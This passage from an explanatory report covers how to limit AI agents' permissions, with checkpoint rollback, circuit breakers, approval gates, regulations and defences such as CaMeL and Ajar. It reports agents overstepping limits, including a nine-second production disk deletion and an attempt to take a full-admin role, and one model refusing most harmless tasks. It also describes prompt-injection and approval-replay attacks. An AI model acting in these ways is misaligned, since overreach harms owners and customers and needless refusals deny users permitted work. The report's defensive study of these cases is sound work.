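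Changes in other systems are harder to reverse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, a system that saves the local state and records a compensating action for each remote change, such as cancelling an order the agent has placed. Some changes, such as sending an email, have no compensating action, and where one exists it can fail. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in their survey of agents that keep state between sessions, so most owners can't assume their agent has it.

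The breaker should also save the evidence before anything erases it. AgentCity's design pauses the agent and copies its full context, the output that triggered the freeze, its tool calls and messages, and any unfinished results. It then stores a fingerprint of the copy so investigators can detect later changes. The copy may contain passwords and private data, so it needs the same protection as a full transcript.

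After a suspension in AgentCity, a panel of at least five people can declare a false alarm and restart the task, correct the instructions, give the task to another agent or end the mission. A panel that size is impractical for a small firm. A simpler rule would let the user who started the task restart it after a minor alarm, such as a high number of calls, but require a second person to approve the restart if the agent used a decoy credential or tried to delete something. The agent should never have permission to restart the task.

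### Restarting without repeating actions

After a false alarm, AgentCity restarts the task from the beginning. If the agent paid an invoice before the freeze, it might pay that invoice again.

Many agent programs can save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state that an operator can restore later. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why restoring one is dangerous. In the paper's example, an agent creates a random reference number and sends Bob $500. A service that Bob controls then returns a faulty message that crashes the agent, and the software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no record of the payment, so it creates a new reference number and pays again. The bank would have recognised a repeated number, but it treats the new one as a separate payment.

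The researchers tested this with the Claude Code program running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten restored runs paid twice, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. Setting the model to its most predictable mode doesn't reliably prevent double payments, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make a used approval usable again. In another example, a manager approves deleting one customer's data and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the service checked only the approval's signature, but the service rejected such attempts when it kept its own list of used approvals.

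These tests were small and used simulated services, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated or leftover actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including OpenClaw and Claude Code. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises another 2026 study in which checkpoints led to double payments and unauthorised mail forwarding.

The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would keep a log of irreversible actions outside the agent's restored state. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent tried to pay Bob $500 again, ACRFence would return the original receipt without making another payment. If the recipient had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. It would also warn the agent about approvals the agent had already used. Zheng and colleagues had not built or tested ACRFence, and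 they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be tricked by an attacker.

For payments, ordinary software can do much of this without a second model. The runtime can give each approved invoice one permanent reference number and attach it to every attempt to pay that invoice. If a restore leads to a second attempt, the bank receives the same number and rejects the duplicate.

Once the cause is known, the agent can restart in the half-open state. The runtime gives it the log of completed actions, and a person approves its first few changes before it returns to normal work.

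### Irreversible actions need a check beforehand

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and most monitors would have reacted too late. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Such a monitor can find a problem spread over a whole session and prevent the next one, but it can't stop a deletion that finishes in seconds. Even StepShield's measure of early detection allows an alarm three steps after the harm begins. That may be soon enough to interrupt a slow data leak, but not a deletion that takes one command.

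Irreversible actions therefore need a gate, a check that holds each action until someone or something approves it. A fixed rule can recognise many of these actions quickly. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) mentions a Microsoft toolkit that enforces its rules in under a millisecond. Only the actions the rule flags have to wait for a slower review.

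The gate can be far more cautious than a general monitor because it handles so few actions. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions a day, two of which are irreversible. A monitor that wrongly holds 5% of all actions would cause 250 interruptions a day. With the same error rate, a gate that checks only the two irreversible actions would cause one unnecessary hold every ten days on average.

A second model shouldn't be the only reviewer. Anthropic's monitor missed over-eager actions, such as the PocketOS deletion, in 17% of its test cases. People are also unreliable when they see too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans. Most individual requests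 may have been harmless, but the gap suggests that people look harder when a decision is less frequent and its purpose is clearer. A request to delete a disk should name the disk, state whether it holds live data and warn if deleting it will also delete the backups.

The gate also has to control every route to the action. A check on the agent's listed tools would have missed the PocketOS deletion, which went through the terminal. The owner can close such routes by giving only the gate the credential needed to delete the disk. The gate attaches the credential to a call after approval, and the hosting company will refuse deletion requests sent any other way.

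## Who should set these limits, and what do official guidelines ask?

A gate on deletions works only if the owner keeps the powerful credential away from the agent and the hosting company offers a weaker one for everyday work. Most of the other limits also depend on several parties: the developer of the agent program, the organisation that deploys it, the cloud platform that runs it, and the user who gives it tasks.

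Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide this work in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. A companion report covers agents.

### Who can enforce each measure

Under the companion report's guidance on least privilege, the developer ties permissions to the current task instead of the agent's lasting identity, and builds in checks that run before each tool call. The deployer adapts those permissions to its own work, decides which actions need fresh approval, and limits the agent's access to the host machine. The cloud platform supplies isolated environments with restricted files and network access. Whoever controls the product is responsible for isolation. If a company sells a finished agent, that company is responsible. Otherwise, the deployer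 and the cloud platform share the responsibility.

The guidance on least privilege doesn't list separate duties for users. An employee who only types requests usually can't change the limits. But someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop is both the deployer and the user, and has no cloud platform to isolate the agent.

The table applies the same division to all five measures.

| Measure | Who can enforce it | If each party leaves it to another |
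|---|---|---|
| Task-scoped permissions | The online service, through the tokens it issues; the runtime or a proxy, by checking each call | The agent works with its user's full access |
| Task-scoped data | The deployer, through access rights and lists of sources; the developer, through tools that return single fields | One permitted query loads whole records |
| Deletion of leftovers | The runtime or cloud platform for files and memory; the model provider for its own copies; the issuing service for credentials | The sandbox disappears, but the token still works |
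| Rate and concurrency limits | The runtime, the deployer's proxy, or the service that receives the calls | Each sub-agent stays within its own limit, and nobody limits the total |
| Circuit breaker | Whoever controls the machine, together with the service that can revoke the credentials | The monitor raises an alarm, and the agent carries on |

At PocketOS, any of three parties could have prevented the deletion. The maker of the agent program could have confined the agent to the files for its task, PocketOS could have kept the account-wide token out of the agent's reach, and Railway could have delayed deletions made through its API.

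A limit can also be set but not enforced. In *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns that a network restriction may have no effect because of settings elsewhere in the system. The deployer then believes that the platform is blocking the agent's connections when it is not. IMDA recommends testing each limit by asking the agent to do something forbidden, such as opening a file it should not be able to read.

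### China's March 2026 guidance on OpenClaw

China's national computer emergency team issued an alert about the AI agent OpenClaw on 10 March 2026. The alert described OpenClaw's default security settings as relatively weak and warned against excessive system privileges, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026).

A day later, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued "six dos and six don'ts", which include least privilege and strict limits on internet exposure, as Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reported. The Chinese text is more specific and varies by type of work. Offices should put OpenClaw on a separate part of the network, grant minimal permissions and keep complete logs. Software and operations teams should run it in a virtual machine or sandbox, never give it administrator rights, and require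 a person to approve important operations.

Those teams should also keep a blacklist of dangerous commands. This is the weakest part of the advice, because a blacklist allows everything it doesn't list, the reverse of a fail-safe default. It could easily have missed the API call at PocketOS.

On 22 March the emergency team and an industry association published guidance for different groups. It advises ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container, avoid administrator privileges, and keep private data out of its environment, according to the state broadcaster CGTN. It advises cloud providers to assess and harden the machines they rent out. A separate warning to industrial companies, published on the news site Huanqiu, advises them as a rule not to give OpenClaw system-level permissions, because a wrong command could stop a production line or damage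 equipment.

### China's May 2026 policy

On 8 May, three Chinese regulators published a broader policy on agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls implementation guidelines. An official said in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that agents' autonomy and elevated permissions had created risks of privacy leaks and unauthorised actions.

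The policy sorts decisions into three tiers, according to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Only the user may make some decisions, others need the user's authorisation, and the agent may make the rest by itself. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and to overrule them, and the agent must stay within what the user authorised.

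The article on these tiers doesn't say which actions belong in each. A company could therefore justify letting its agent delete files without asking by placing deletion in the third tier, or justify making it ask every time by placing deletion in the second. The idea is sound, but engineers need a list of the actions in each tier before they can turn it into permissions.

The policy also separates sectors by risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the policy relies mainly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A small firm that uses OpenClaw as an office assistant is therefore largely responsible for setting the assistant's limits, even if it has access to everything the firm owns.

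### Singapore's framework and case study

IMDA published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. In it, IMDA asks developers to use least privilege to limit each agent's tools, and to enforce those limits through authentication and authorisation. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, organisations should also require human approval at defined points, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits that users set themselves.

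IMDA's OpenClaw case study of 14 May turns this into practical advice. It lists actions that need a person's approval, including payments, running code in production, deleting critical data and sending messages on the organisation's behalf. The Chinese policy has no such list. IMDA also wants the system to enforce the approval, since an agent may "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

Several of its recommendations match designs that researchers have tested or proposed. A deployer should run several narrow agents instead of one that can do everything. The agent should handle only placeholder tokens, and a proxy outside it should insert the real credentials for each request. The proxy can also cap the rate of outgoing requests. The kill switch, network rules and logging should all run where the agent can't change them.

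A good reason to put these controls outside OpenClaw is that a flaw in the program may let an attacker get around its settings, but doesn't automatically give the attacker control of a separate proxy. According to IMDA, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April 2026, over ten of them critical.

In the case study, IMDA also recommends rebuilding a compromised agent's environment from a clean image and checking its memory and connected services, because a restart may leave a planted instruction in place. It adds that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. An owner who restarts the machine to stop a faulty agent could therefore erase the evidence.

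Two weeks later, Singapore's cyber security agency directed readers to the case study in CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

### Guidance from the US, allied agencies and OWASP

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in 2026. Working with an industry consortium, it has suggested several levels of trust for agents' tools, depending on the setting. According to Bengio and colleagues, NIST also plans reports on security controls for AI systems that will continue its work on threats involving several agents.

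Several national cybersecurity agencies jointly wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which warns, among other risks, of failures that spread from one agent to another. That risk is also the main reason to give all the agents on a task one shared budget.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, recommends more specific controls: checking access before each tool call, limiting the rate of calls and detecting attempts to get around least privilege. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* also recommends setting a limit in advance on how far one failure can spread, and checking every sensitive call against a rule written in code.

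### How precise the texts are

The table compares the two Singapore texts with the security articles of China's May policy.

| Measure | Singapore Consensus | IMDA's OpenClaw case study | China's May 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Fit the current task and change with it | Narrow roles, no administrator accounts, access only to the files and applications needed | Stay within the user's authorisation |
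| Data | Restricted file access | No passwords, financial records or other sensitive data | Research into protecting personal information |
| Leftovers | Clear each session's memory and state when it ends | Revoke tokens after use, rebuild after a compromise | No specific rule |
| Speed and parallel work | Rate limits on tools, system-wide controls for groups of agents | Rate limits in a proxy | No specific rule |
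| Suspension | Shutdown outside the agent, in stages from slowing to termination | Separate kill switch, automatic safeguards where possible | Stronger means of intercepting and blocking |

None of the three gives a number for retention, rates or suspension. IMDA says tokens should be "short-lived" but doesn't say how short, so a deployer could apply the word to a token that lasts an hour or a month. The Singapore Consensus leaves the threshold for suspending an agent to the deployer. It also leaves the safe retirement of agents, including revoking credentials and ending background tasks, to future work.

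A fixed numerical limit would be hard to justify at present. AgentCity's limit of 40 tool calls is untested, and a rate that suits an invoice assistant would be far too low for a team of coding agents. But a guideline could require each deployer to choose a limit, write it down and test that the system enforces it. An inspector could check that the deployer had done this without knowing what the right limit is.

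### What is binding

Bengio and colleagues reviewed official frameworks and concluded that least privilege for agents "is not yet an enforceable regulation". Singapore's case study offers practices that users "can consider adopting", and NIST's and OWASP's guidance is voluntary. China's May policy directs regulators to develop rules, but its security articles set no fines.

The EU's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system through a stop button or something similar. It doesn't require automatic suspension, and an ordinary office assistant usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

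The law firm Reed Smith warns that companies using agents in China must already comply with laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Its lawyers advise companies to check for "silent collection", where an agent captures personal data but never shows it in its answer, in their compliance reviews. PrivacyPeek measured this kind of excess. Loading a whole record to report one field could therefore be a legal problem as well as a security risk. Companies must also report security incidents to the regulator within four hours of detecting them, but this deadline doesn't affect how soon they stop the agent.

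Reed Smith's lawyers find existing law unclear on how to divide liability for a loss caused by an agent among the agent's developer, the model's provider, the deploying company and the employee. They recommend settling this by contract. Without such a contract, each party has some reason to hope that another will pay.

### Signs of compliance

There is little public evidence on whether anyone follows the guidance, though Chinese state bodies did act on it. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the central government had warned agencies and state enterprises not to install OpenClaw on office computers. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences published its own checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* (roughly, "Checking for security risks in OpenClaw and other open-source AI agents"). It tells staff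 and students to run OpenClaw under a dedicated low-privilege account, never as an administrator, and to use an access token of at least 32 characters. The checklist shows that the advice reached the university, but not whether people there follow it.

OpenClaw's defaults are less encouraging. The Chinese emergency team criticised them in March, and IMDA called them permissive in May. Version 2.0 still leaves the sandbox off by default.

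According to Reed Smith, a Chinese standards committee's draft guidance on agents like OpenClaw suggests that companies keep a register of approved agents, listing the person responsible for each agent and the access it has. This would make compliance easier to measure, because an auditor could compare the register with the permissions the agents actually hold.

### Mandatory defaults or the deployer's choice

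The excess permissions in nearly all GitHub workflows suggest that most deployers accept whatever settings work, which is one argument for mandatory defaults. A restrictive default still lets deployers broaden access, but they have to choose to. IMDA argues that accepting the risks of broad access "should be an intentional decision", not the result of overlooked settings. Broad access can also harm people who had no say in the settings, such as the car-rental customers in the PocketOS case.

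On the other hand, only the deployer knows what the work requires. Even Noyan's classifier often withheld permissions that tasks needed, and a legislator would have far less information about each task than the classifier had. Users who meet too many refusals may turn off every protection. Detailed rules would also soon be out of date, since OpenClaw had published more than 100 updates by the end of April. Because OpenClaw is open source, anyone can also remove a default from their own copy.

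The last objection is weaker than it looks because many people get agents from companies that package them, and a rule could apply to those companies. Tencent had launched a range of products built on OpenClaw by March, according to Caixin Global. China's regulators have another reason to be cautious about strict defaults. The government wants AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027, and strict defaults might slow that down, although a few widely reported losses could also slow adoption.

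The two positions conflict less if the rules cover only settings that hardly depend on the task. Almost no legitimate job requires an agent to be able to disable its own kill switch. A delay before a deleted database is permanently erased causes most customers little inconvenience, and Railway added one to its API after the PocketOS incident, though no law required it. The rules could also require services to offer their narrowest token first. Deployers should decide how many files an agent may delete in a minute and how long its memory should last, because they can measure what normal work looks like.

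## How much productivity do the limits cost?

Limits on an agent reduce productivity in several ways. The agent may fail a task because it lacks a permission, or have to wait until someone approves a request. Checks take time, and a monitor sometimes stops an agent that was doing nothing wrong. If the runtime clears the agent's memory after each task, the user has to repeat instructions. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

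Researchers have measured some of these costs much better than others:

| Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Failed tasks | Several benchmarks compare completion with and without a defence |
| Approval prompts | Usage data and one large experiment, nearly all from Anthropic |
| Delay | A few prototypes, from 1–6% extra time for MiniScope to about 85% for AgenTRIM |
| False stops | Rates of wrongly blocked actions, but rarely the minutes lost |
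| Lost memory | Small tests, such as Pedada and colleagues' |
| Writing and maintaining rules | Almost none |

Most tests of a defence measure only how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. In their review of authorisation designs, Surapani and colleagues argue that a fair test should also include attackers who adapt to the defence, and should measure false denials, delay, the number of approvals users have to give and the effort of writing the rules. They find that studies almost always leave out false denials. Without that figure, a system that denies everything looks perfect on security, so they want security and false denials measured on the same realistic work.

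Delay is probably the smallest of these productivity losses when ordinary software does the checking. Surapani and colleagues estimate that checks that account for the task and who delegated it may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds each. At 200 milliseconds each, 200 checks would add 40 seconds to a session. Finding out why an agent lacks a permission will usually take a person longer than that.

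### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August the figure was 97%. The company attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop reading them closely.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve requests without reading them carefully. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads each one carefully will also approve 97. The rate also leaves out requests that users have chosen not to see. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line program had written a rule that always allows certain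 terminal commands. Most of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

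Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain this decline, but it can't be the main reason testers missed the commands, because they approved about five in six even early on. Many may never have read the prompts closely, or may not have recognised the danger.

The testers were not working on their own code, so developers with something to lose might do better. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often people or the classifier would have blocked harmless ones.

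Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which published the experiment when it made automatic approval the default. Independent evidence mostly concerns how people grant access in general. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which users and programs exercised only 1% of the permissions they held. This suggests that people grant far more access than is needed, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read an agent's requests.

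### Fewer prompts through sandboxing

Anthropic has tried two ways to reduce the number of permission prompts. In October 2025, its *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for Claude Code's terminal. The operating system stops commands, and any programs they start, from changing files outside the current project folder. All network traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which connects only to approved addresses. Within these limits, the agent runs commands without asking. If it tries to reach something outside them, the user gets a permission request.

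Anthropic reports that sandboxing an agent, with limits on its file and network access, cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Tighter limits can therefore save work, because a person has less reason to inspect a command that can't do much damage. Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send private files to an attacker, and without the file limit, it could escape from the sandbox.

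The 84% figure counts prompts, so it doesn't show how many minutes users saved or whether the agent finished more tasks. Anthropic's engineers may also be better than most at setting up a sandbox. The company later called sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and any work that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. In May 2026, Anthropic added that many of its most surprising security failures had involved this kind of containment.

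### Automatic approval by a classifier

Anthropic's second response was auto mode, in which the two-stage classifier described earlier takes over most approvals. File reads and searches need no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, since users can review those edits through version control. The classifier reviews the remaining actions, such as terminal commands and connections to outside services.

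The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. It also removes tool outputs, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. In one case inside the company, the classifier caught an agent trying to use a role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing data.

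After a block, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, and the program turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A false block therefore usually leads to one retry. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the time lost is probably small. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that cost and delay may be slightly affected. The greater weakness is the 17% miss rate for over-eager actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

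The company's evidence that auto mode raises productivity is weak. On its Team and Enterprise plans, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). But these users chose auto mode, and people who rely heavily on agents may have submitted more anyway.

At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show whether the blocks were useful or mistaken. If a typical session has 25 checked actions, with a 0.4% chance of a false block on each, and errors are independent, false blocks alone would affect about 10% of sessions (1 − 0.996²⁵).

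Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the claim that auto mode is at least as safe as manual approval, but users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and the two groups may have done different work.

### CaMeL: a stronger guarantee for some lost tasks

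A classifier can always miss a prompt injection. CaMeL, a stricter defense that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary but can't call any tools. If the notes contain an instruction to email the salary list to a stranger, the list isn't sent, because the program has no step that does this.

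Planted text could still change the data that passes through a legitimate step. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, CaMeL checks these labels against security policies. A policy might stop the program from emailing private data to someone who has no right to see it.

CaMeL fixes the plan too early for some tasks. If an ordinary agent reads in the notes that the sales figures are in another file, it can open that file. An agent using CaMeL can do so only if the planning model anticipated the step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that most of the tasks lost under CaMeL failed because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data.

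Estimates of the loss vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system, and that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two models. CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with one model and 71% with the other when its security policies were off, but only 37.5% with each when they were on. The two studies used different models and settings, so no single figure describes how much CaMeL reduces productivity.

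Later work has recovered some of the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues' agent, RANDORI, lets the planning model mark particular outside data as trusted in the program it writes, where a reviewer can find the exception. RANDORI completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. The comparison covered only 16 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

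The two successful attacks show why some lost productivity may be unavoidable. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. RANDORI blocks this attack if it isn't allowed to mark the file as trusted, but then the agent can't make the legitimate payment either. A rule based on where data came from can't distinguish a real bill from a fake one in the same file.

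Better models also reduce the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models in a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 lost far fewer tasks than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, presumably because they write plans that anticipate more possibilities. (Fable 5's results are harder to interpret, because Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks even when no attack was present.)

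The limits still greatly reduce the productivity of agents that operate a computer through its screen, where each step depends heavily on what appears next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), large commercial models kept at most 57% of their performance under a similar design.

### Ajar: measuring the privilege a defence leaves open

A defence can allow harmful actions and still show a low attack success rate in tests. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment, but the notice contains an attacker's instruction to redirect a different payment. If the model ignores the instruction, the attack counts as failed, even if the defence would have allowed the transfer. A later model might follow the same instruction, and the defence would not stop it.

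In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measure this gap by testing the defence directly on calls that the agent never made. They built 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. Each test presents a single call at a particular point in a task and records whether the defence allows it.

Each call that the task doesn't need gets a weight based on the harm it could do: 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The privilege left open is the total weight of the unneeded calls that the defence allows, divided by the total weight of all unneeded calls. If the unneeded calls are three reads and one transfer, a defence that allows only the reads leaves 3/30 = 10% open, and one that allows only the transfer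 leaves 27/30 = 90% open.

Ajar also measures the share of necessary calls that the defence allows. Sharma and colleagues then ran the tasks in full, with and without each defence. The table shows their results when Claude Sonnet 5 made each defence's decisions. Permission Assistant uses a model to predict whether the user would allow each call, and AC4A enforces a policy that a model writes once, at the start of the task.

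| Defence | Privilege left open | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks completed without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 92.4% → 89.0% |

These results suggest that limits don't have to make agents much less productive. Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of privilege open, yet agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks under Progent. Much of the productivity lost under AC4A must therefore come from rules that fit the tasks badly. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its rules during a task, the privilege left open rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls allowed hardly changed. The updates therefore removed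 unneeded access without blocking many more necessary calls.

Agents completed fewer tasks under four of the five defences, and Progent's score fell by 5.2 points when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its rules, so the results also don't support the claim that limits don't reduce productivity. The privilege labels and instruction tested on ToolPrivBench raised safe completion on most models, but they are only advice to the agent.

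Auto mode refused the fewest legitimate calls of any defence except Progent. In a shared set of tests, it refused at most 2.5% of them, while the other four defences refused between 5.4% and 32.3%. But it left about three times as much privilege open. A list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on how the agent uses them, would have left 35.5% open.

This is a useful but imperfect outside check on Anthropic's claims. AgentDojo has no coding tasks, and Anthropic built auto mode for coding. Sharma and colleagues also had to instruct the agent to propose each test call, and it didn't always do so. The gap between auto mode and the others is large enough to be convincing, but the differences among the other four are within the margin of error.

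### An invented example: 100 tasks a day

The benchmarks count failed tasks, but a company also needs to know whether the protection is worth the lost time. Suppose a team runs 100 agent tasks a day and each minute of staff time costs $1. Its limits withhold a necessary permission from 21 tasks, the same rate as Noyan's classifier, and each takes someone five minutes to fix. One task a day ends in a false stop that takes 15 minutes to review. The team loses 21 × 5 + 15 = 120 minutes a day, or $120.

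Suppose that without the limits, one task in 100,000 deletes something important, at a cost of $50,000. That would happen about once every four years. If the limits prevent 90% of these deletions, they save an average of 100 × (1/100,000) × $50,000 × 0.9 = $45 a day. In this case, the limits cost more than they save.

Changing a single assumption can reverse the result:

| Assumption changed | Cost of limits per day | Expected loss avoided per day |
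|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $45 |
| Limits withhold a needed permission from 2 tasks instead of 21 | $25 | $45 |
| One task in 10,000 causes a deletion | $120 | $450 |
| Good backups cut the cost of a deletion to $5,000 | $120 | $4.50 |

The chance of a deletion has the largest effect and is also the hardest to estimate. With the other assumptions unchanged, the limits increase productivity overall if a deletion would otherwise happen at least once every 375 working days. A team could use agents for a year without learning whether its own rate is above or below that, but it can measure false denials and false stops within a few weeks.

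The calculation so far leaves out the prompts that containment removes. Suppose the team answers 500 prompts a day at ten seconds each, which takes 83 minutes. If a sandbox removes 84% of them, as one did at Anthropic, it saves 70 minutes. The net cost of the original limits then falls from $120 to $50 a day, close to the $45 that the limits save. If the limits withheld permissions from only two tasks, the team would save 45 minutes a day even if no deletion happened.

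Containment can therefore save work, but only for people who were answering prompts. A team that already bypasses them has no prompt time to save, so the sandbox only lowers its productivity. Writing the rules also takes time. Spending one working day a month on them averages about 23 minutes per working day, which would cancel a third of the saving from fewer prompts.

An average can also understate the danger of a rare loss. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can still have a good average. A large company can absorb a $50,000 loss every four years, but a small firm might close after the first one, so it could reasonably pay more than $45 a day to avoid it.

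People may bypass limits that are too inconvenient. Surapani and colleagues warn that developers work around controls that make the approved route harder than the alternatives, and Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts were leading its engineers to bypass checks entirely. If the team bypassed the limits on a quarter of its tasks, the expected saving would fall from $45 to about $34 a day.

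The team can reduce the lost time and the temptation by applying its strictest limits only where they matter most. Suppose five of the 100 tasks need access to live data, and the other 95 run in a sandbox that contains no credentials for it. At the same error rates, the strict limits would take about six minutes a day instead of 120, plus the upkeep of the sandbox. They would still prevent most of the damaging deletions, provided that the sandbox keeps the other 95 tasks away from live data, which PocketOS's staging environment failed to do.
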